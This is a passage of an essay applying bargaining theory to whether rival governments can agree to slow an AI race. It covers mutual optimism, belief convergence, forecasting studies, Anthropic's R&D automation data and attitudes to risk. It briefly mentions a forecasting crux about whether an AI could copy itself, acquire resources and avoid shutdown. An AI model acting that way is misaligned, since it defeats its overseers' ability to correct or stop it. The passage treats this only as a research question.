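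Their other objection is that different priors explain very little. They ask what a prior represents if it does not come from education, culture or experience. They think saying that nations fight because their priors differ is nearly a tautology, like saying that nations fight because they like to. They do accept that a model with different priors can be mathematically consistent.

This is a good objection to a theorist who explains every war by different priors, but it is weaker when forecasters have no past record to start from. Any estimate of the speed of an AI takeoff has to begin with a comparison. One analyst may compare AI research to older industries and expect progress to slow. Another may think that comparison is useless once machines can do research. Two governments would not learn which analyst is right by exchanging files.

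Fey and Ramsay's broad definition of information also makes a complete exchange much harder. A foreign government could not learn a strategist's schooling and thirty years of experience from files. A disagreement that remains after the exchange could still block a treaty. Fey and Ramsay might therefore attribute it to private information, while Smith and Stam might attribute it to different priors.

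The distinction matters more for the remedy. If the two governments disagree because they have different information, exchanging honest estimates should make their forecasts converge, as it did in the example. If they disagree because they have different priors, each can hear the other's estimate, accept that it is sincere, and still keep its own.

### Can confidence on both sides cause a war?

Even if secrets leave both sides confident, they may lose that confidence once they think seriously about each other. Fey and Ramsay (2007) illustrate this with a dice game in *Mutual Optimism and War*. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. If they tie, they pay only the fee. If either refuses to play, neither pays anything.

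If Alice would play with any roll of 4 or more, so would Bob, because he can reason in the same way. A 4 could then at best tie, so she should play only with a 5 or 6. Bob will have worked this out too, so a 5 can do no better than tie either. That leaves only the 6s, and two players with 6s are sure to tie and lose their fees, so neither plays, whatever they roll.

Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for war. They assume that the two states have a common prior, that war is costly, and that war occurs only if both sides stand firm. Either side can choose a settlement instead. Both also know when a war is about to happen. Take all the situations in which they would fight. Averaged over those situations, each side must expect to do at least as well by fighting as by settling:

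chance of winning − cost of war ≥ share in the settlement.

Adding the two sides' inequalities gives 1 − combined costs ≥ 1, because their chances of winning sum to 1 and so do their shares in the settlement. This is impossible if war costs anything, so no such situation can exist.

The result still holds under some kinds of poor reasoning, such as when leaders ignore bad news or fail to draw conclusions from a warning that never came. But it requires that leaders never rule out the truth, and that any two sets of possibilities they might consider either have nothing in common or fit one inside the other. A government that can estimate its rival's strength only to within one grade fails the second condition. If the true grade is 2, it thinks 1, 2 and 3 are possible, and if the true grade is 3, it thinks 2, 3 and 4 are possible. These sets overlap without either containing the other, so the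 proof no longer guarantees peace.

The proof also depends on the common prior. Without it, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning need not sum to 1. In the earlier example, A gives itself 0.7 and B gives itself 0.6, for a total of 1.3. Suppose the settlement would give A 0.55 and B 0.45. A expects 0.6 from war and B expects 0.5, so both would stand firm, although either could have had peace.

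The reasoning in the dice game also fails when both sides have the same evidence. Alice loses confidence because she can infer something about a die she cannot see from Bob's willingness to play. If she knew that he had seen exactly what she had, she could infer only what he believed. Similarly, if two governments had exchanged all their files, A's confidence would give B no new evidence, and B would have no reason to revise its estimate unless it thought A was the better judge.

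Fey and Ramsay also show that different priors and errors in reasoning are two descriptions of the same behaviour. Any model in which states share a prior but process information badly has an equivalent in which they reason perfectly from different priors, and vice versa. The states face the same choices and expected results in both. Fey and Ramsay prefer to speak of errors, which at least explain the disagreement, but they consider the choice largely a matter of taste. Fearon's bounded rationality and Smith and Stam's different priors are therefore much closer than the argument over rationality suggests.

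### An enforced peace

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar replied that peace in Fey and Ramsay's model follows from the rule that either side can impose a settlement, and has nothing to do with optimism. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of victory and would lose 0.25 by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. If the settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2, the side with 0.2 would rather fight. In Fey and Ramsay's model it cannot, because its opponent can choose the settlement for both of them, but a real state in that position could attack.

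Slantchev and Tarar think the usual model, in which one state makes an offer and the other accepts or fights, explains the danger better. The earlier example in which only A knew its strength is a model of this kind. In Slantchev and Tarar's terms, B was optimistic when it made the low offer, and so was the strong A that refused it. War occurs in their model exactly when both sides are optimistic. B takes the gamble if its probability that A is strong is below

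(difference between A's possible chances of victory) ÷ (that difference + combined costs).

With the earlier numbers, this is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds. B put the probability at one half, so it gambled.

They also doubt that results about betting carry over to crises. Only a confident person wants to bet, so an offer to bet is good evidence of confidence. In a crisis, a weak state may also appear willing to fight, hoping that its rival will back down before war begins. The rival cannot safely infer strength from this apparent willingness, so the step-by-step reasoning that stopped Alice and Bob does not begin.

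Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, object that only one state in this model has private information, and that the other state's "optimism" is about whether its offer will succeed rather than about the war. They say that mutual optimism exists in bargaining when the two sides' expected values from war add up to more than the prize. For example, if the prize is worth 1 and A and B expect 0.6 and 0.5 from war, their expected values add up to 1.1. This condition is the same as saying that the gap between the two sides' estimates exceeds their combined costs.

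In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) find that mutual optimism predicts war poorly when both countries have secrets and either can attack. Two countries can fight even when each prefers peace given its own information. In the paper, peace gives each country half of the prize. Each is equally likely to be one of three types, and one type has a weakness that gives either of the others a 0.65 chance of beating it. All other matches are even. A country without the weakness therefore puts its chance of beating an unknown rival at 0.55. If war costs 0.1, fighting is worth 0.45 to it, less than the 0.5 it gets from peace.

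But suppose the country expects any rival without the weakness to attack. Its own decision then matters only if the rival holds back, which would mean the rival has the weakness. Attacking such a rival is worth 0.55, so the country attacks. Two countries without the weakness can therefore go to war, though they can also stay at peace if each expects the other to hold back.

These arguments cast doubt on mutual optimism as a general explanation of wars between states with secrets. They do not show how a fixed division could satisfy two governments that have no secrets but stand by different forecasts, when the shares they expect add up to more than the whole prize. Slantchev and Tarar describe a similar case when they discuss accounts of war that do not assume rationality. A leader who is sure of his superiority and thinks his opponent cannot see the obvious will not change his mind, whatever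 the opponent does.

### Why the same disagreement can block a treaty but not cause a nuclear war

Whether a disagreement blocks a deal depends on what happens if the two sides don't reach one. Suppose A and B keep their estimates of 0.7 and 0.4, and for simplicity use them for both A's chance of winning a war and the share of the prize A would gain by racing. As before, each side measures its losses relative to the value of the prize.

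| What happens without a deal | Loss to each side | Least A accepts | Most B lets A have | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A race that both think cheap | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| A race that both think costly | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes, if A gets between 0.5 and 0.6 |
| A nuclear war | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | Yes, on any division |

If a nuclear war would inflict a loss of 0.9 on each side, A expects a net payoff of −0.2 and B expects −0.3, so both would rather give up the whole prize than fight. Their disagreement would not lead to war, though a bluff or a commitment problem still might. If both thought they would lose little by racing, the disagreement could still stop them from agreeing to slow down, and they would remain at peace and keep racing.

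The danger of AI itself can make racing less attractive. If the risk of catastrophe is 15%, the figure from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, and a catastrophe would destroy the prize, then racing with no other downside is worth 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595 to A and 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51 to B. These values still add up to more than 1, so the risk would have to be about 23% to make a deal possible.

A catastrophe would presumably do harm beyond the loss of the prize. If each government counts the deaths and destruction as a further loss equal to the prize, a 15% risk of catastrophe lowers the value of racing to 0.445 for A and 0.36 for B. They can then agree on any split that gives A between 0.445 and 0.64 of the prize.

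A slowdown requires both governments to take the risk seriously, however. If B dismisses it, B still expects 0.6 from racing and will let A have no more than 0.4. A wants at least 0.445, so they do not agree to slow down, even though A fears the race.

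## Whether more evidence makes forecasts about AI converge

Two governments with different priors may hear each other's forecasts and keep their own, but both can also watch AI develop for themselves. New models come out every few months, and both governments see the same public test scores. Over time, this shared evidence might bring their forecasts together.

### When opinions merge

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that partly supports this expectation. Suppose two people start with different priors, observe the same stream of data and revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, their predictions about the rest of the stream will eventually agree if neither person completely rules out anything the other thinks possible, a condition called absolute continuity. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of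 David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes such people as rational and "not too opinionated".

The condition is stricter than it sounds because it covers the whole endless stream of evidence. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time, and another is certain that it does so 60% of the time. Both accept that any run of ten tosses could happen, but each rules out the long-run frequency the other expects, so no number of tosses will change either mind. If each allowed even a small chance that the other was right, enough tosses would bring their forecasts together. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that beliefs generally fail to merge, and that theorists can avoid this result only by placing real restrictions on what people believe.

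The theorem also puts no limit on how long convergence can take. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of a fast takeoff at 90% and 10%, and agree that each new piece of evidence is twice as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it isn't. After three such pieces, they are at about 99% and 47%. They come within 7 points of each other only after seven pieces. Governments that have to decide on a slowdown this year may not get that much evidence.

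### Two readings of the same benchmark jump

Those forecasters agreed about what the evidence meant. Suppose instead that A and B both start at 50% for a fast takeoff but interpret the evidence differently. A new model then scores far higher on a benchmark than its predecessors. A thinks such a jump is four times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if one isn't. B thinks it is only half as likely, because B suspects that laboratories tune their models to benchmarks when real progress slows. Under Bayes's rule, each multiplies its odds by its own ratio, so A goes from even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, and B goes to 1 to 2, or 33%. They now disagree after seeing the same evidence, though neither made an arithmetic error.

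This can destroy a deal that was previously possible. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning a war was either 0.8 or 0.4, and the bargaining range ran from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose the chance is 0.8 if takeoff is fast. After the jump, A estimates its chance at 0.72 and B estimates it at 0.53. A wants at least 0.62 and B will concede at most 0.63, so the bargaining range has almost disappeared. If they read a second jump in the same way, A will want at least 0.68 and B will concede at most 0.58, so no deal is possible. If A had been the one to suspect tuning, the same two jumps would have widened the range.

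Forecasters may still disagree about who was right even after a long series of scores. Standard results showing that beliefs merge as evidence accumulates assume that people know how likely each signal is under each possible truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, drop that assumption and find that an arbitrarily small doubt about what the signals mean can leave a substantial disagreement that no amount of data removes. This happens only under certain conditions, which they identify.

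In the benchmark example, an endless series of scores would show A and B exactly how often jumps occur, but perhaps not whether that frequency indicates a fast takeoff or tuning. They could learn to predict next year's scores equally well and still disagree about takeoff. A takeoff would end the doubt, but by then it would be too late for the bargain.

The political scientist John Bullock makes a similar point about voters. He shows that learning need not create agreement even among perfect Bayesians, so partisans who do not move closer together as they learn are not necessarily biased, though many people assume they are. Likewise, a government that sees its rival draw the opposite conclusion from a benchmark cannot infer that the rival is lying or irrational.

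### An experiment with AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, has tested how much argument changes the forecasts of people who disagree about AI. Its forecasting tournament in the summer of 2022 revealed large disagreements between domain experts and generalist forecasters about the main risks to humanity. In April and May 2023, it brought members of the opposing camps together in a follow-up study.

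*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a study with 22 participants. The "concerned" group were domain experts, and the sceptical group were mainly superforecasters, people with exceptional records in predicting world events. Each group estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

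The two groups then looked together for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For each crux, participants estimated how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the answer were yes and if it were no.

Neither group changed its estimate much. The journalist Dylan Matthews reported that the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Resolving one of the best cruxes would on average close only about 5% of the remaining gap, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 20.

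Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's conditional estimates have to average out to their present estimate, so people who are confident now can't also expect to change their minds much. For example, a sceptic at 0.12% who would rise to 1% if a crux came true must think it has at most a 12% chance of coming true.

The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics' median forecast was a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become so dangerous, which also matters to governments deciding whether to slow down.

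Matthews concludes that a lack of information does not explain the disagreement, because the study exposed participants to a lot of new information and contrary opinion. That seems right for these 22 people. But FRI chose them because they disagreed, so the study does not show how readily forecasters usually change their minds. Two months of argument also does not show how they would respond to several years of new AI models.

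According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated near-term progress. Superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI then achieved. This is a good reason for them to expect faster progress in future. It does much less to settle the argument about catastrophe, because the experts had erred in the same direction and because a sceptic can accept that AI is improving quickly without thinking that it will kill everyone.

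### One company's numbers, several conclusions

A dispute about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how forecasters handle newer evidence. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced an R&D Automation Index. The index rates the company's research tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full AI autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", which Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* defines as meaning that AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It did none of the work with full autonomy (AL5).

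According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in its internal work logs, Slack messages and other documents for July. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to judge AI's work.

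The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calls these results impressive but stresses that none of the work was fully autonomous. He also cites OpenAI figures showing that its models could complete research tasks without help 80% of the time only if the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes. He estimates that the research feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

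Benjamin Todd, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended the trend in the same Anthropic data and projected that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Naam and Todd disagree about whether a rise from 1% to 26% is much evidence about the tasks that AI cannot yet do alone, though neither disputes the data in the chart.

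The index measures how much work Claude does and doesn't track how fast the resulting models improve. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR reached a higher estimate in November, after eleven weeks of access to the company's data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

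This evidence changed minds. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, also reports that some experts now expect self-improving AI sooner than they had before. Forecasts can move closer together when a new measurement is surprising enough, but readers can still disagree about the data, the definitions and the models that connect the data to a forecast.

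### Data, definitions and models

Disclosure could end some of the disagreement about data. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that capability jumped once and the pace did not change lastingly. Data on unreleased models make that argument harder to maintain. They helped raise the estimated acceleration on Anthropic's capability index from about 1.7 times, in an earlier company document, to 1.9. Outsiders cannot check much of the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He called the details commercially sensitive and warned that they could show other developers how to go faster.

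Even with access to the redacted evidence, METR remained uncertain. It writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it all.

Measurements can't resolve disagreements that come from definitions. People use "recursive self-improvement" both for AI that makes human researchers more productive and for a runaway loop that ends in superintelligence. Naam distinguishes five types and thinks AI has made real progress only on the first two. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that an earlier Anthropic essay warned of losing control over AI when it had shown only faster coding under human direction. A reader could accept every number in that essay and still agree with Marcus about the label "recursive self-improvement".

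Anthropic's own documents show how much can depend on wording. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 9 November the company said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day the company told investors it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second about where the company's research is heading.

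The "twice as fast" figure also depends on the comparison period. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress at the frontier had already sped up by 90% in April 2024. Today's pace would probably look even faster compared with the years before that.

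People who share data and definitions still disagree about how to model the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across METR's alternative ways of analysing the benchmark scores. With models from every developer included, the estimate is 1.4 times. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. B had the same kind of suspicion about the benchmark jump.

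Another disagreement is about how much more productive staff must become before progress doubles. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a gain of about 40 times. Its author is very sceptical, guesses that about 5 times would be enough, and reads another group's model as implying about 8. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. If the whole company had sped up that much, progress should have more than doubled on the two lower estimates, but not on Anthropic's. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and had already objected in May when Anthropic used a small staff survey to argue that the risk was low (METR, 2026).

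Forecasts of the feedback loop show a similar gap. On the figures from Cunningham and colleagues, the effect of better AI on research would have to be about 1.7 times its estimated size to sustain an acceleration (15% per index point rather than 9%). Naam's multiple is three to six times higher. A government could not learn which calculation to trust from more staff surveys.

### From forecasters to governments

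METR's work at Anthropic is closer to an exchange of files than anything rival states have attempted, and it brought the two organisations' estimates close together. Brinsa reports that the private version of Anthropic's August report put the acceleration just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The two organisations still described the result differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two governments whose estimates differed so little could bargain easily, unless a treaty imposed duties at exactly 2.

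But Anthropic had invited METR in, and the two were not competing. A rival government would see the redacted version. Unlike FRI's participants, it would also have reasons not to revise its stated forecast. A leading state that admits its lead may not last weakens its claim to a large share, so it may keep announcing a confident forecast that its own analysts have abandoned. Domestic politics can have the same effect. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. A president's public remarks may differ from his analysts' forecasts, but a rival has to bargain with the president.

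Unlike FRI's participants, governments can settle without agreeing about the odds. In the earlier example of a race, A expects to gain 0.7 of the prize and B thinks A would gain only 0.4. A catastrophe would destroy the prize and do further harm of equal value, and racing has no other downside. Suppose A puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, like the concerned group at the end of the study, and B puts it at 0.12%, like the sceptics.

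Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.36 to A and about 0.6 to B, so both would prefer a slowdown that gives A between 0.36 and 0.4 of the prize. No deal was possible when A put the risk at 15%. A's higher estimate makes one possible, but on terms that favour B, which sees almost no danger. FRI's figures cover all AI-caused catastrophes by 2100, not the risk that a race would add, so they only illustrate the size of the disagreement.

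## Risk-seeking and attitudes to unknown odds

Governments that agree about the odds can still fail to settle because of their attitudes to risk or to odds that nobody can estimate.

### Preferring all or nothing

Suppose A and B agree that a war would give each an even chance of the whole prize and cost each 0.1. B is risk-neutral, so it values a share x of the prize at x. A is risk-seeking and values the same share at x². The whole prize is still worth 1 to A, but half of it is worth only 0.25.

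War is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A. A will accept a share x only if its value to A, x², is at least 0.4, so x must be at least 0.63. B also expects 0.4 from war, so it will let A have at most 0.60. They cannot agree, although neither has private information and both accept the same odds. If A were risk-neutral too, both would accept any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6.

The gap is small and would close if each side's costs were about 0.12. It also depends on which side is stronger. With costs of 0.1 each, A's taste for risk blocks a deal only if A's chance of winning is between about 0.18 and 0.62. With a 70% chance, A would accept no less than 0.77 of the prize and B would concede up to 0.8, so a deal is possible. A risk-seeking government is therefore easier to satisfy when it is well ahead than when it is level or somewhat behind.

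In a war where the winner takes the whole prize, it makes no difference to A whether its even chance of winning comes from known odds or from an average over several possibilities. Uncertainty about AI matters to a risk-seeking government when a contest can also end in partial success. Suppose A and B expect a race to leave A with half the prize on average, but the less they know about the takeoff, the wider the spread of possible results.

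| Equally likely results of the race for A | Value to A after costs | Least A accepts | Most B lets A have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every case | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The average is the same in each row, yet A demands more as the results spread out, until no deal is possible. Here a shared unknown does cause harm. A risk-averse government would instead accept less as the spread grew. Fearon points out that if both sides are risk-averse, they prefer some settlements to war even when war costs nothing, and they may also gain by insuring each other. A risk-seeking A would prefer an agreed lottery for the whole prize to a war with the same odds, if both sides could be trusted to honour the result.

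### How rare are such governments?

Fearon doubts that many leaders are risk-seeking, because leaders normally want to keep their territory and power. He compares risk-seeking leaders to compulsive gamblers, and the comparison assumes that they gamble repeatedly. A leader who staked the state on ten 50-50 gambles in a row would have about a one in a thousand chance of surviving them all. But this argument is weaker for a government that expects a single race to settle everything, because it might plan to gamble only once.

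A declining power may choose war without being risk-seeking. Suppose A holds half the prize today but expects to end up with 0.2 of it whatever agreement it signs. A risk-neutral government would then prefer a war with an expected value of 0.4, and the cause of the war would be a commitment problem. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, criticises scholars who treat the choice of an uncertain option as proof of a taste for risk. A cautious leader will also choose an uncertain option if it is good enough.

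One of O'Neill's examples is the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France, both losing their empires, sent troops to Egypt and the United States stayed out. A study of the crisis described Britain and France as risk-seeking. O'Neill replies that the comparison could show at most that they were more willing to take risks than the United States was. They might still have preferred getting half of what they wanted for certain to an even chance of getting all of it.

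Domestic politics can make a leader gamble even if the country would rather not. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, model leaders who must keep the loyalty of part of the group that holds them in power. That group's support depends on how an international conflict turns out. This gives leaders "institutionally-induced" risk preferences and, under certain conditions, leads them to choose a risky war. The model produces this result without private information.

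For example, suppose A's leader cares only about staying in office, and will lose office if A gets less than 0.7 of the prize. B will not concede more than 0.6, which would be no better for the leader than 0. War offers an even chance of staying in office, so the leader fights, even though A's citizens might have been delighted with 0.6.

Some statistical evidence suggests that a state's institutions affect its attitude to risk. Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002), in *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, find that democracies are more risk-averse, and that states moving from autocracy to democracy are more willing to take risks than states with stable governments. But they use an indicator developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, and O'Neill objects to measures of this kind. One version infers a state's attitude to risk from how exposed its policies leave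 it to attack, so a state could score as cautious only because the policy it wanted for other reasons happened to be safe.

### Choices that feel like losses

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, gives another reason why a normally cautious government might gamble. According to the theory, people judge results as gains or losses relative to a reference point. They tend to prefer a certain gain to a gamble, but will gamble to avoid a certain loss.

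The reference point can decide whether a deal exists. Suppose A feels any gain or loss as the square root of its size, with the same even odds and costs of 0.1. If A starts from nothing and regards its share as a gain, war is worth 0.4 to A, the same as a share of 0.16, since the square root of 0.16 is 0.4. If A regards the whole prize as already its own, war means an even chance of losing everything plus the cost of fighting, which A feels as a loss of 0.6. Giving up 0.36 feels equally bad, so A demands at least 0.64. A risk-neutral B will concede at most 0.6 in either case, so a deal exists only when A regards its share as a gain.

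Both sides could see a deal on AI as a loss. The leading state might feel that a cap on training takes away a lead it has earned, while the trailing state might feel that the cap makes its inferiority permanent.

Experiments with legal disputes support the basic idea. In *Decision making in civil disputes*, participants who saw their position in a positive frame were more willing to settle than those who saw it in a negative one, whether they played the plaintiff or the defendant. In a second experiment, willingness to settle depended on both the frame and how likely participants thought they were to win.

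Evidence about national leaders is harder to interpret. Some political scientists claim that leaders take excessive risks after losing territory or reputation. O'Neill points out that calling a risk excessive assumes a correct valuation of the leader's aims, which these scholars do not supply. He also suspects them of choosing to study gambles that failed. For instance, prospect theorists might study John F. Kennedy's disastrous invasion at the Bay of Pigs but not his successful blockade of Cuba.

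### What "risk-averse" means

O'Neill has a more basic objection to how international relations scholars use the term. A person is risk-neutral about money if they value $100 for certain exactly as much as an even chance of $200 or nothing. This definition works because money has equal units, so amounts can be averaged. Most decisions about wars and treaties involve several aims with no such measure. Nobody can measure where a negotiated pause falls between losing an AI race and winning it, so calling a government risk-averse about that choice has no definite meaning.

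Fearon partly anticipates this when he writes that the meaning of his assumption depends on what the states are bargaining over. O'Neill accepts the assumption for territory, which has a natural measure, but asks how it would apply to disputes over things that have no such measure.

Even where a measure exists, whether a party counts as risk-seeking can depend on which measure is used. In the first example, let x be A's share of the world's AI chips, and suppose A wants chips only for military strength, which grows with the square of its share. A is then risk-seeking about chips but risk-neutral about strength. It still demands 0.63 of the chips, so there is still no deal, but the cause is how chips translate into strength rather than A's temperament.

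O'Neill's definition needs no such measure. Suppose a person must choose between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of winning both a sports car and a speedboat or winning neither. The second guarantees exactly one of the two, each equally likely. Both gambles offer a 50% chance of the car and a 50% chance of the boat, so the choice doesn't depend on which prize the person prefers. Someone who prefers the first gamble is risk-seeking, and someone who prefers the second is risk-averse.

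Fearon notes that if the prizes were a left shoe and a right shoe, everyone would seem risk-seeking, because one shoe is of little use without the other. A government could likewise prefer an even chance of getting everything to a certain half. Advanced AI models may be of little use to it without the chips to run them, or a large lead may be worth little if it falls just short of being decisive. Fearon's comparison suggests that reckless leaders are rare, but even sober leaders could commonly have aims like these.

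### Unknown odds

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a puzzle about two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the same colours. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single estimate of the odds explains this, because someone who thinks red is less likely than black in the second urn should prefer that urn when betting on black.

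Economists call uncertainty with unknown odds ambiguity, and a preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. This is different from risk aversion. O'Neill notes that a person can dislike unknown odds but enjoy a gamble with known odds, and cites a review of several experiments that found no correlation between ambiguity aversion and risk aversion.

A cautious person might judge each option by the worst odds that seem plausible, and an optimist by the best. Suppose A and B agree that A's chance of winning a war is between 0.3 and 0.7, that neither knows anything that would narrow this range, and that war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1.

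If both are pessimists, A counts on a 0.3 chance of winning and expects 0.2 from war. B fears that A's chance is 0.7 and its own only 0.3, so B also expects 0.2. They can settle on any share for A between 0.2 and 0.8. If both are optimists, each counts on a 0.7 chance and demands 0.6 of the prize, so no deal is possible.

Two optimists behave like the rivals who had different forecasts, since A acts as if its chance were 0.7 and B acts as if A's chance were 0.3. But both believe that A's chance lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so sharing their estimates would not bring them closer to a deal.

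Most people are probably somewhere in between. Suppose each side puts weight w on the worst case and the rest on the best case. Each then expects 0.3w + 0.7(1 − w) − 0.1 = 0.6 − 0.4w from war. A deal is possible if these two amounts add up to no more than the whole prize, which requires w to be at least 0.25. If the sides' weights differ, only their average matters, so an outright optimist could just manage to settle with a rival that put half its weight on the worst case.

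More generally, suppose the plausible odds extend a distance d on either side of their midpoint, and war costs each side c. The width of the bargaining range is

2c + 2d(2w − 1).

If w is one half, the last term is zero and the range is as wide as it would be with known odds. Greater ignorance widens the range if w is larger than that, and narrows it, possibly to nothing, if w is smaller. For example, if the odds could lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, a deal would require a weight of at least 0.375 on the worst case, instead of 0.25. Whether shared uncertainty about AI helps or hurts bargaining therefore depends partly on the bargainers' temperament.

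### When the treaty is uncertain too

A real agreement on AI would have an uncertain future, unlike the treaty assumed so far, which was a safe alternative to an uncertain war. Algorithms might improve so much that a cap on computing power no longer limited anybody, or one side might be much better placed when the agreement ended.

Suppose the two sides are considering a treaty that splits the prize equally, and that racing has the same odds and costs as the war. The treaty's terms give each side half, but each thinks it could end up with anything from 0.1 to 0.9 of the prize. The table shows what each side expects from its options.

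| How both sides judge unknown odds | Racing | A treaty sure to give half | A treaty that could give 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the worst case | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| By the midpoint | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| By the best case | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Pessimists sign a reliable treaty but race when the treaty is uncertain, because they fear the uncertain treaty more than the race. Optimists do the opposite. Changing the agreed split would not help the pessimists if the uncertainty stayed the same, because each side needs to expect at least 0.2 and the two sides' worst cases under the treaty add up to only 0.2. In this example, pessimists can settle only if a treaty could move each side's share by no more than 0.3 in either direction.

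Caution about unknown odds does not necessarily restrain a government that does race. *Ambiguity aversion in the all‐pay auction and war of attrition* analyses two contests that resemble a race in some ways. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins, much as rival developers all pay for their data centres. More ambiguity leads bidders who place a low value on the prize to bid less and those who place a high value on it to bid more. In a war of attrition, in which rivals keep paying until one gives up, ambiguity can reduce everyone's spending.

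### What bargainers and officials do

An experiment with medical liability cases resembles the situation in which only the outcome of fighting is ambiguous. Fobian and Christensen-Szalanski (1993), in *Ambiguity and liability negotiations*, had participants negotiate as plaintiffs and defendants who could settle or go to trial. When one side put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 20% and the other at 80%, high ambiguity about the estimates produced two to five times as many settlements as low ambiguity. People may hold out less firmly when they do not trust their estimate of the odds. Ambiguity also affected defendants, who stood to lose money, differently from plaintiffs, who stood to gain it.

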